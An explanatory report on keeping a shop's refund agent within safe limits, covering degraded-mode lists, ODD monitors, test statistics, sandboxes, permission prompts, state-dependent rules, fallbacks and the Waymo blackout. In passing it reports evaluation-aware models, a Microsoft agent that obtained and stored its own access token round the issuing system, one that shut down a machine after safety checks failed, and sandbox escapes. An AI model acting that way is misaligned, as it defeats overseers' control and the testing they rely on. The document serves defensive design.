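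The list doesn't cover a policy search outage, so the agent takes no new refund cases while that tool is down. It also stops taking them when a time limit runs out. The email row requires the order database to work because its failure would be the next most critical one. Without the database, neither the customer nor the shop would have a record of the refund.

The order database row works like the entry for the captain's heater. Last night's copy doesn't include today's refunds, so the agent has to get that information from another source before paying. Locking the lookups to the copy is like securing a valve, because the database might otherwise switch back to live data halfway through a case.

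An MEL applies only until take-off. If something breaks in the air, the crew follow the flight manual and its emergency checklists. The shop can likewise use its list to decide whether the agent may start a case, but a tool may fail a second later. The harness should therefore repeat the check before each side effect and have a separate procedure for cases already under way.

Combinations of broken items are harder to handle. The FAA asks airline staff to consider how several broken items might affect one another, including items that may fail during the flight, but it gives no general method. The shop could avoid the problem by allowing only one row at a time and stopping new cases if a second tool fails. If each of the five tools were out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be working 95.1% of the time, and exactly one of the four listed tools would be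 out another 3.8%. The list would then cover about 99% of the time. It would cover less if one cause, such as a network fault, often took down several tools together.

### ODD monitors and the conditions that nobody names

An ODD monitor is software that compares current conditions with a written operational design domain (ODD). In Bensalem and colleagues' design for language-model agents, the monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent is inside its ODD. The same estimate of the world always produces the same verdict, which helps auditors reconstruct what happened. The monitor can still restrict only part of a task. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The monitor blocks the visit to one room because it is closed for a clinical procedure. The corridor to another is dim but still within the ODD, so the robot may use it at a limited speed.

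Dario and colleagues measured how much an operational design domain (ODD) monitor helps their runway-finding model. The ODD requires the aircraft to be within a cone of positions and angles leading to the runway, in clear daylight and good weather. The monitor checked only position and angle, because the image data included nothing about the weather. Only 64% of the training images were inside the cone, even though the data was meant for this task, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

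The model made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images, and the monitor rejected 20.5% of the images. We calculate from the published figures that the model was wrong on about 22% of the rejected images and 20% of the accepted ones, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught almost as many errors. The cone's edges bear little relation to where this model starts to fail, although the cone describes a normal landing, which is a sensible thing for a designer to specify.

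The researchers then degraded the images without changing the recorded positions, so the ODD monitor could not detect the change. With the heaviest random noise, the model made errors in 82% of images. A simple check of brightness, colour saturation and similar properties rejected every one of these images, but it missed most of the errors caused by a moderate frosted blur. The two checks complement each other. Together with a third monitor of the model's internal features, they caught about half the errors on the ordinary test images, but also rejected 31% of all images unnecessarily.

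A language-model agent probably has many such unnamed conditions. A designer will think of "payment service down", but probably not of "error message attached to the user's turn instead of the tool result". In Woo and colleagues' study, that difference was enough to change how often one of the models stopped. Requiring an exact version match offers some protection, because if any file in the harness changes, its hash changes too, whether or not anyone knows why the change matters. This doesn't help with changes outside the shop's control, such as a courier's new format for tracking numbers, or with a rented model whose files the shop can't inspect.

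### Deriving the list from data

The shop could also let its records determine the boundary. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition xᵢ as an anchor and score how close a new condition x is to it:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The score is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly it falls, and gives anchors with close neighbours a wider reach than isolated ones. The overall score combines all the anchors:

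α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If a new condition scores 0.6 for one anchor, 0.5 for another and nearly 0 for the rest, its overall score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if this score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set by conformal calibration. If they also have examples of conditions that must stay outside, they shrink the reach of the most influential anchors until all these examples score low enough.

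The kernel method handles combinations better than a list of separate ranges. Suppose the shop tested slow payments only with fresh order data, and old order data only with fast payments. Separate ranges for payment speed and data age would accept slow payments with old data, a combination the shop never tested. The kernel method would give that combination a low score because no anchor is near it. In one test, Christensen and colleagues left out a region of the data and checked how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the anchors, accepted 54.7% of them. Their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once they supplied examples from the excluded region.

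They also tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they knew, using about 622,000 and 386,000 recorded states. More than 99% of the conditions it accepted were inside the ODD. But at the calibrated threshold, it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions in one part and 46% in the other, because the records did not cover large parts of the ODD. An agent with such a monitor would often stop when it could safely continue. The score falls gradually, so an operator could respond in stages, for example by warning staff at one level and withdrawing the payment tool at a lower one.

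Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If the agent paid some customers twice during last month's slow spells and nobody noticed, the method would place slow spells inside the ODD. The shop should therefore build the ODD only from runs it has checked. The method also relies on distances between numbers, which makes sense for reply times and the age of data but not for model versions.

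### Why the shop can't test everything

Suppose each of the agent's five tools can be working, slow, returning wrong or old data, or down. The table shows how long it would take to test every possibility once if each test takes one minute and the tests run one at a time.

| What the shop tests | Number of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every configuration | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 17 hours |
| Every change in one tool's condition | 1,024 × 5 × 3 = 15,360 | 11 days |
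| Every change from one configuration to any other | 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 | 2 years |

A tool slowing down and a tool recovering count as separate changes. The table leaves out budgets, permissions, versions and reviewers. Adding these four conditions, with two values each, would multiply the number of configurations by 16. The table also leaves out actions in progress when a tool fails.

Software testers often reduce the number of tests needed by using pairwise testing, in which every combination of two tools' conditions appears in at least one test. Five tools with four possible conditions each form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations, for a total of 160. Because each test sets the conditions of all five tools, it covers 10 combinations at once, and 16 well-chosen tests cover all 160.

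Those tests would reveal any fault that depends on only one or two tools' conditions, provided the fault shows up every time. But suppose the agent pays a customer twice only when payment confirmations are missing, the order database is out of date and the email service is down, so the customer hears nothing and writes again. The 16 tests include only 16 of the 64 combinations of conditions for any three tools, so they would have a one in four chance of including this one. Pairwise tests of steady configurations also miss faults that depend on the order in which tools fail.

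The share of tests the agent passes also doesn't show how often it will fail in practice, because that depends on how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual proportions in Germany, it would be 90.7%. The 16 pairwise tests don't reflect an ordinary day either, because each tool works normally in only four of them, and all five tools work normally in at most one.

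Wiesbrock proposes sampling test cases in proportion to how often they occur. This gives an accurate overall rate, but if 2% of refunds happen during a fault, a sample of 300 will contain only about six. The shop also needs separate results for its rare conditions.

### What 300 successful runs establish

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes is the one that makes this probability 5%:

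p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes a series of test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%, which could still mean 100 bad refunds a month for a shop that processes 10,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

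The bound applies only to the conditions from which the shop drew its runs. If every tool was working in all 300 runs, the result is no evidence about outages. A random sample of real traffic is better but can still miss a serious weakness. Suppose 1% of refunds happen during an outage and the agent mishandles all of them. A random sample of 300 refunds would include none of these about 5% of the time, and the agent could then pass every run. The fault-injection experiments also showed that a result for one fault may not carry over to another. Repeating one kettle claim 300 times measures only how the agent handles that claim.

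Getting the 1% bound for each of the 1,024 configurations would take 307,200 runs. The four-row list makes the task manageable by limiting the agent to five configurations, one with everything working and one for each row, and eight changes between normal operation and a row. At 300 runs each, testing all 13 takes 3,900 runs, or 65 hours of one-minute tests. The shop would still have to check that the harness recognises every other configuration and stops new cases, but that is mostly a test of ordinary code.

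### When the model recognises a test

Being a test is one condition that all of a shop's test runs share and its live cases don't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent evaluation prompts differently from deployment prompts. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell the two apart with an AUROC above 0.7.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which artificially changing this awareness also changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. It also cites a 2026 study in which adding or removing a model's statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for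 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

The shop can make its tests harder to recognise as tests by building them from past claims, keeping their typing errors and untidy order histories. It can also replace the payment service with a copy that behaves the same but moves no money. It should also check a sample of live refunds in each listed condition. If the agent fails clearly more often on these refunds than in the tests, the shop can no longer rely on the 1% bound.

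## Sandboxes and permissions as fixed limits on agents

However thoroughly the shop tests the refund agent, it will eventually meet a condition that nobody listed and no monitor recognises. A fixed limit still applies then, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the change. If the agent's payment credential covers refunds of at most £100, a £5,000 refund fails whether the agent is confused, misled by a customer or working from bad data. The makers of coding agents have documented such limits in detail, because these agents run commands on users' own computers.

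### Four layers of restriction

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Developers usually combine it with limited credentials and a policy check on each tool call.

When a user turns on the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the operating system confines the agent's shell commands and every program they start. By default, these commands can read almost the whole computer but write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Even in those folders, they can't change Claude Code's settings files, because editing those files could give the commands more permissions.

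Sandboxed commands also have no direct route to the internet. They connect through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each site's name against an approved list. The proxy doesn't normally read encrypted traffic, so it can't check what a command sends to an approved site.

Limited credentials restrict what an agent can do with the services it reaches. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the proxy inserts the key only in requests to approved sites. Microsoft uses a stricter version for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Each of its placeholders works only once, for a single tool call, destination and operation, so a program that copied one could not use it later.

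The policy check compares each tool call, before it runs, with rules that allow it, deny it or require approval. It evaluates only the request. The operating system restricts the running program, so these limits hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.

The refund agent runs no shell commands, but the shop can build the same layers. The harness can run in a container with access to only the five tools. The order database credential can allow the agent to read orders and mark them refunded, but not to change prices. The payment credential can allow refunds only to the card used for the purchase, and a policy check can hold any refund above £100.

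### Defaults and requests to go further

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox by default, according to *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code starts with its sandbox off and relies on permission checks until someone turns the sandbox on.

| On the user's own computer | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off by default | On by default |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder, temporary folder, folders the user adds | Current workspace, including temporary folders |
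| Network access for sandboxed commands | Each new site needs approval | Off |
| Who reviews requests by default | A second model, in new interactive sessions | The user |

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a second model, a classifier, reviews Claude Code's actions in "auto mode". In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The user decides in Manual mode, through a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)", and the classifier decides in auto mode. Administrators can disable these retries. Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network, and users can send these requests to a reviewer model.

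People are not very good at answering permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at risk, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Staff who approve refunds all afternoon could well tire in the same way.

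Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user therefore starts approving actions when the session is already unusual, although they will have seen few earlier approval prompts.

### What fixed limits guarantee

A hard limit bounds the worst case. If the operating system works and the settings are right, a sandboxed command can't change a file outside its permitted folders, whatever the model outputs. But a limit bounds only the quantity it applies to. The shop's £100 cap applies to each refund, so an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month could pay out £1 million without exceeding it. A further cap of £2,000 an hour would limit losses from a fault before staff reacted.

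These limits also don't check whether a permitted action suits the current state. If the order database returns only half of a four-item order, the agent may pay the customer £65 instead of the £130 owed. The amount is below the cap, the money goes to the right card and every credential is valid, so all four layers allow the payment, as designed.

Microsoft had a similar problem with its cloud agent, which had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. Microsoft summarises the failure as "Right authority, wrong action". It now lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change and blocks deletions. It is also building a guard outside the agent that checks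 the operation, its target and the evidence for it, but describes this guard as the least settled part of the design.

More permissions of the same kind would not solve this. Bensalem and colleagues point out that software can check a plan against a user's instructions and an organisation's policies before it observes the world. Checking whether present conditions are valid requires measurements that arrive later, so a rule about conditions needs access to them.

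Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak data that the agent can read. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) covered a July 2026 incident that showed isolation can fail against capable models.

### Rules that depend on state

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules that take the current state into account. Each rule has three main parts:

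- The **trigger** is an event, such as a planned action, a change of state or the end of the task.
- The **check** is a list of conditions, all of which must hold for the rule to take effect.
- The **enforcement** stops the agent, asks the user, carries out a set action or tells the model to reconsider.

In their example, an agent can transfer money, and a rule requires the user to confirm any transfer to someone who isn't a verified family member. The software checks the rules after the model produces its output and before the tool call runs. A rule therefore still applies if the harness has dropped it from the model's context. Dropping rules this way was the main cause of violations in Ying and colleagues' study.

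The shop could write this rule to remove the agent's authority to pay when order data are incomplete:

```
rule @hold_refund_if_order_incomplete
trigger
    pay_refund
check
    !order_data_complete
enforce
    invoke_action(add_to_approval_queue)
    stop
end
```

When the agent requests the £65 refund, the rule runs `order_data_complete`, a function the shop writes in ordinary code. The function returns true only if the data are less than five minutes old and the item prices, after delivery and discounts, match the payment service's record of what the customer paid. Here the items come to £65 and the customer paid £130, so it returns false. The exclamation mark in the rule means "not", so the rule's condition is met. The harness then puts the case in the staff queue and ends the run without paying. Nobody has to restore the agent's authority afterwards, because the rule checks the data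 again before each payment.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. They wrote one set by hand and had OpenAI's o1 model write another.

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Stopped over 90% of unsafe programs | Caught 87% of risky cases |
| Robot | Stopped every hazardous task | 96% precision, 71% recall |
| Self-driving car | Obeyed the law in every test scenario | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

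Without rules, the robot completed as many as 79% of the hazardous tasks in one category. The rules also lowered its success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%, and we calculate that reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless.

The researchers wrote the manual rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so these results show that the language can express known hazards, but not how many hazards a developer would think of. The rules written by o1 are a somewhat better guide, because the researchers tested most of them on cases o1 had not seen.

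AgentSpec runs inside the agent's framework. Microsoft warns that an agent able to run its own code may interfere with checks in the same environment, so it keeps its checks outside that environment. The refund agent can't run code, but the shop still has to ensure that the rule applies to every route to a payment, for instance by using an external gate like Khan's.

### Failing open and failing closed

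The name of the function in the refund rule matters. Suppose the shop had called it `order_data_incomplete` and removed the exclamation mark. If the payment service did not answer and the function returned false by default, the rule would allow the refund, while the original version would block it.

A control fails open if it allows actions when it can't work, and fails closed if it blocks them. Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it, although a setting can make Claude Code exit instead. Its auto mode fails closed, denying an action when the server that should review it returns no verdict. Codex also blocks an action if its reviewer model fails or times out.

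For the shop, the consequences depend on which service is down.

| Service that is down | If the harness fails open | If the harness fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy service, which checks refunds against the rules | Pays refunds that nobody has checked | Delays refunds that are mostly fine |
| Identity service, which confirms who is approving | Lets anyone who can open the queue approve £250 | Prevents staff from approving anything |
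| Log | Pays refunds without a record | Stops all refunds because a disk is full |

Suppose the policy service is down for an hour each month, which affects about 14 of the shop's 10,000 refunds. Failing closed makes those 14 customers wait, while failing open means the shop pays all 14 unchecked. If 5% of requests break the policy, fewer than one of these payments would be wrong on average, so the shop might reasonably choose to fail open.

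But the calculation assumes that the outage is unrelated to the refunds. The network fault that disabled the policy service might also be cutting off half the order data. A fraudster who noticed that the checks were off could submit 200 claims in the hour, and failing open would give fraudsters a reason to cause another outage. Payments should therefore fail closed. Order lookups could continue for customers who have already proved who they are.

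As with a halt to the model's output, the harness must still be able to record any payment it has already made. It can also write "about to pay £40 on order 1182" to the log before it pays. If the log is down, that write fails before the money leaves the shop's account.

### Permissions, credentials and budgets that run out

A harness may cache recent answers from the policy service instead of querying it every time. The agent can then continue through a short outage, but a cached permission can outlast the facts it was based on. If answers are cached for ten minutes and staff withdraw the agent's payment permission at 14:00, the agent may keep paying until 14:10. The shop could cache facts that rarely change, such as the £100 cap, and recheck the order data before each payment.

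Permissions can also outlast the conditions in which they made sense. In Claude Code, a user can write a rule that approves a command in advance. If the sandbox then blocks the command, the same rule approves running it outside the sandbox. The user may have considered the command safe only because the sandbox restricted it.

Credentials usually expire, and this could happen just after the agent pays for a kettle. The agent then can't update the order or check whether the payment succeeded. In an early test at Microsoft, an agent whose access token had expired obtained a new one and saved it for later use, bypassing the system meant to issue it. Microsoft now issues and renews credentials outside the sandbox. Before each payment, the shop's harness could check that the credentials for the remaining steps will last long enough. If credentials were single-use, the retry queue would have to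 request a new one before repeating a payment, and the harness could first check whether the original payment had gone through.

Running out of tokens can interrupt a transaction in the same way. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, enforce token budgets in software outside the agent. Each part of a task receives its budget once, and retries don't renew it. Before a model call, the software sets aside the most tokens the call could use, then returns what is left over. The agent therefore needs more credit than it will spend:

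Y = maxⱼ (c₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the number of tokens that call j uses, and qⱼ is the number set aside for it. Suppose the refund agent makes three calls, one to look up the order, one to pay the customer and one to record the refund.

| Call | Tokens set aside | Tokens used | Credit needed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Pay the customer | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
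| Record the refund | 6,000 | 2,000 | 13,000 |

The agent uses only 9,000 tokens in total but needs credit for 13,000. With a budget of 10,000, it could pay the customer but not record the refund. The shop's budget check before each payment therefore has to use the credit that the remaining calls need, not the tokens they will probably use.

Chen and colleagues keep a separate recovery budget for interrupted tasks, and nothing can refill it. Before the agent resumes, the software checks the organisation's own records. It preserves actions that succeeded and may retry those that didn't happen. If it can't establish an action's outcome, it doesn't repeat the action.

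Tests of this system covered customer-service and other tasks and included simulated attacks designed to waste tokens, for example by returning enormous tool results. With the largest results, the system used 77% fewer tokens than the same agent without budgets. Success on ordinary tasks was about the same. Under the three kinds of attack, success was 55% to 64% with the recovery budget and 21% to 31% without it. A budget that simply cuts the agent off would therefore leave many tasks unfinished, although these figures don't show how often the cut-off came between a payment and its record.

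### Errors in the boundary

All these controls enforce a boundary that someone has drawn, and that boundary may be wrong. In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a Codex-based agent 40 maintenance tasks in a company's code. The agent did each task twice, once with only the request and once with an added "Boundary Contract" listing which files it may edit, may only read, must change or must leave alone. Another agent wrote each contract from prepared information about the code, without seeing the expected answer.

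| | Request only | With a Boundary Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fully acceptable changes | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits missed | 62 | 34 |
| Accuracy in choosing files (F1, maximum 1) | 0.440 | 0.682 |

The contract also points the agent to the relevant files, so some of the improvement may come from that guidance. In the 21 tasks where the agent edited at least one of the same files under both conditions, the number of fully acceptable changes still rose from 7 to 11. The pilot covered only one company's code, and reviewers judged the changes without running the full set of software tests.

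Even with a contract, 22 of the 40 changes were not fully acceptable. Some contracts were too narrow or left out a file that the change required, and in other cases the agent reached the right files but wrote the wrong code. The contracts were only advisory, so the agent could in principle work around a mistake in one. If a sandbox had enforced them, a missing file would have made the correct change impossible. Eun and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask a person or another agent to extend the boundary, or extend it alone and record why. Letting the refund agent raise its own cap would defeat the cap's purpose, so the shop would need a person to approve any increase.

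The shop will probably notice if the boundary is too narrow, because the agent's requests will fail. If the agent can pay refunds but lacks permission to record them, the first test should reveal the problem. A boundary that is too wide may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Microsoft found that its agent could still carry out one blocked action another way, and that a connected tool server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it.

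People can also respond to narrow limits by setting much looser ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these allowed practically any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules.

The shop could look for excess permissions by recording which ones the agent uses in a month, but if the month has no outages, the record will miss permissions needed only during one. For example, when the order database is running on last night's copy, the agent needs to list earlier refunds from the payment service, a permission it may never use otherwise. The shop should test the agent in every degraded mode on its list before removing any permission.

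## Falling back to a safe state and returning to service

A fixed limit can stop the refund agent from making a bad payment, but the shop still has to deal with the case the agent was handling. The fallback is for this. It is the simpler behaviour a system switches to when it leaves its tested envelope. Control engineers have a well-established design for fallbacks, and the condition that makes it work also applies to refunds.

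### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has four parts:

- An **advanced controller** performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe.
- A **baseline controller** is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers have verified it.
- A **monitor** watches the state of the system and the advanced controller's next command.
- A **switching rule** decides which controller is in charge.

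Because safety depends on the last three parts, engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof each time they change the advanced controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues add in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller.

The design works only if the switch happens while the baseline controller can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety constraint now, and recoverable if the baseline controller, starting from there, can keep meeting them from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but braking can no longer save it. A car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, is in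 a recoverable state only if

v² ≤ 2ad

At 20 metres per second, braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. The switching distance has to be slightly longer because the monitor checks the state only at intervals. If it checks every tenth of a second, the car could be 26 metres away at one check and 24 metres away at the next, which is too late to stop in time. The rule should therefore switch at any distance below 27 metres, or further out if the car could also speed up between checks.

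Many systems are too complicated for such a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the baseline controller from the current state and check that it reaches a known safe state. For a car, that state might be standing still, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so it might circle in clear airspace instead. The further ahead the monitor has to simulate, the less accurate its prediction may be.

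Another weakness of the original design, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, is that it protects only against faults in the advanced controller. A crash in the baseline controller or the switching logic removes the protection. If the shop's harness runs the agent, the monitor and the fallback in one process, a single crash could stop all three.

### Ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force uses the same idea on F-16 fighters, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

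In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded cockpit voice told the pilot to pull up, and the instructor shouted the same order over the radio three times, but the pilot was unconscious and couldn't respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

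Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has made 12 saves and spared 13 pilots' lives, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The two counts probably date from different years. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, since little else can save an aircraft that is seconds from the ground with an unconscious pilot. They don't show how often the system fails to act or acts when it shouldn't.

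Unnecessary activations matter because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. According to Air Combat Command, Auto GCAS should activate only when needed to prevent a collision. That favours switching late, but the system must still switch while the aircraft can recover. Auto GCAS can meet both requirements because engineers can calculate an F-16's path during a pull-up quite accurately. Pilots can also override the system, Defence Blog reports.

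### What replaces the trusted controller for an agent

The shop can't describe a refund with equations of motion, and it has no simpler agent that it can prove safe. But ordinary code can do a few things reliably, such as blocking payments, looking up a request's status with the payment service, writing a record and putting a case in the staff queue. In Bensalem and colleagues' design for language-model agents, the software restricts the plan or hands over to a person when the operational design domain is invalid or degraded. For a refund, the right response also depends on how far the payment has got.

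The table compares five fallbacks for a £40 refund that the agent leaves half-completed.

| Fallback | Before the payment request | Request sent, outcome unknown | Paid but not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only operation | Customer waits, and no money moves | Agent can look up the outcome but can't record it | A later session may pay again |
| Finish the transaction | Pays on a decision that may be wrong | Repeating the request may pay twice | Code records the refund and sends a standard email |
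| Undo it | Nothing to undo | Works only if the service can still cancel the request | Shop has to take £40 back from the customer |
| Hand over | Staff decide whether to pay | Staff ask the payment service | Staff record it, if they reach the case in time |
| Stop | Customer waits, and no money moves | Nobody knows whether the customer has the money | A later session may pay again |

The three columns need different fallbacks. Before the payment request, stopping is enough, as long as someone tells the customer. Once the payment has gone through, it is usually better to finish by having code record the payment and tell the customer. This is true even if the agent should not have approved the refund, because staff can correct a recorded mistake more easily than one they can't see. If it is unclear whether the payment went through, code should query the payment service and hand the case to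 staff if it gets no answer.

Undoing an action is often another side effect that needs its own permission and can fail halfway. The customer may already have spent the £40 on another kettle.

The Simplex condition applies fairly directly to refunds: a refund is in a recoverable state if code could bring it to a safe state without further help from the model. Before the agent pays, the refund is almost always recoverable. Afterwards, it is recoverable only if code can find out what happened and either record it or pass the case to someone who can. Just before the payment, the harness should therefore check the log and the credentials, and confirm that the payment service responds to queries about past payments. If the harness instead waits for an alarm after the payment, the fallback may need the same broken service.

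The shop might want a second language model as its fallback, for instance to write a sensible message to each affected customer. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that engineers need not verify the baseline controller in advance if software checks its commands while it runs. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s provably avoided collisions even though their neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The shop could similarly let a second model draft the message and have code reject any draft that promises a payment date. The proof doesn't apply to the shop's system, though, because it depends on predicting what each command will do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) notes that any switching rule is limited by how well designers can describe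 the states from which recovery is possible. For an agent, that description is a list of the cases designers have thought of.

### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the end point of a fallback is called a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that a vehicle moves to when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip, to reduce the risk of a crash. Some risk remains, since a car stopped on the hard shoulder is safer than one travelling at full speed with failing sensors but can still be hit.

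The safety of a fallback depends partly on where the vehicle stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a clarification that the standards body SAE proposed for the UN's rules, under which a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain would have to aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE also observed that the regulatory text did not define an unsafe place or require makers to report a vehicle that ended its fallback in one. A maker could therefore count a stop in the middle of a junction as a successful fallback.

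### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point that day. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks early in its deployment out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

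The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. The times below come from Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
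| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests clearly exceed their usual volume |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
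| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or nearly two per car. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city can't separate these causes precisely either, but it identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

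Waiting was a reasonable fallback for a single car. If a remote worker answers in a few seconds, the car loses little time and avoids a possible crash. But every car relied on the same group of workers, and one cause made many cars request help at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, observed that stopped robotaxis were blocking each other, so someone might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

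The hotline that the city used to report stuck cars was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to this Waymo line for first responders, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Suspending the ride service did not clear the streets at once, because the cars still had to park or get back to a depot.

Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge, but Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, disagreed, saying that California loses power all the time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also quotes experts who suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to remote staff. Waymo's later filing attributes the slow responses to the number of requests. Under either explanation, the fallback would have depended on remote help that the blackout could overwhelm or cut off.

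Since then, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now send instructions to the fleet during a region-wide outage, so that cars at dark lights don't need to ask for confirmation. This should help with the backlog, but it removes a human check in the situation Waymo designed that check for. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars usually handle dark signals, but some crossings presumably included a human confirmation, so they don't show how well the cars would do alone.

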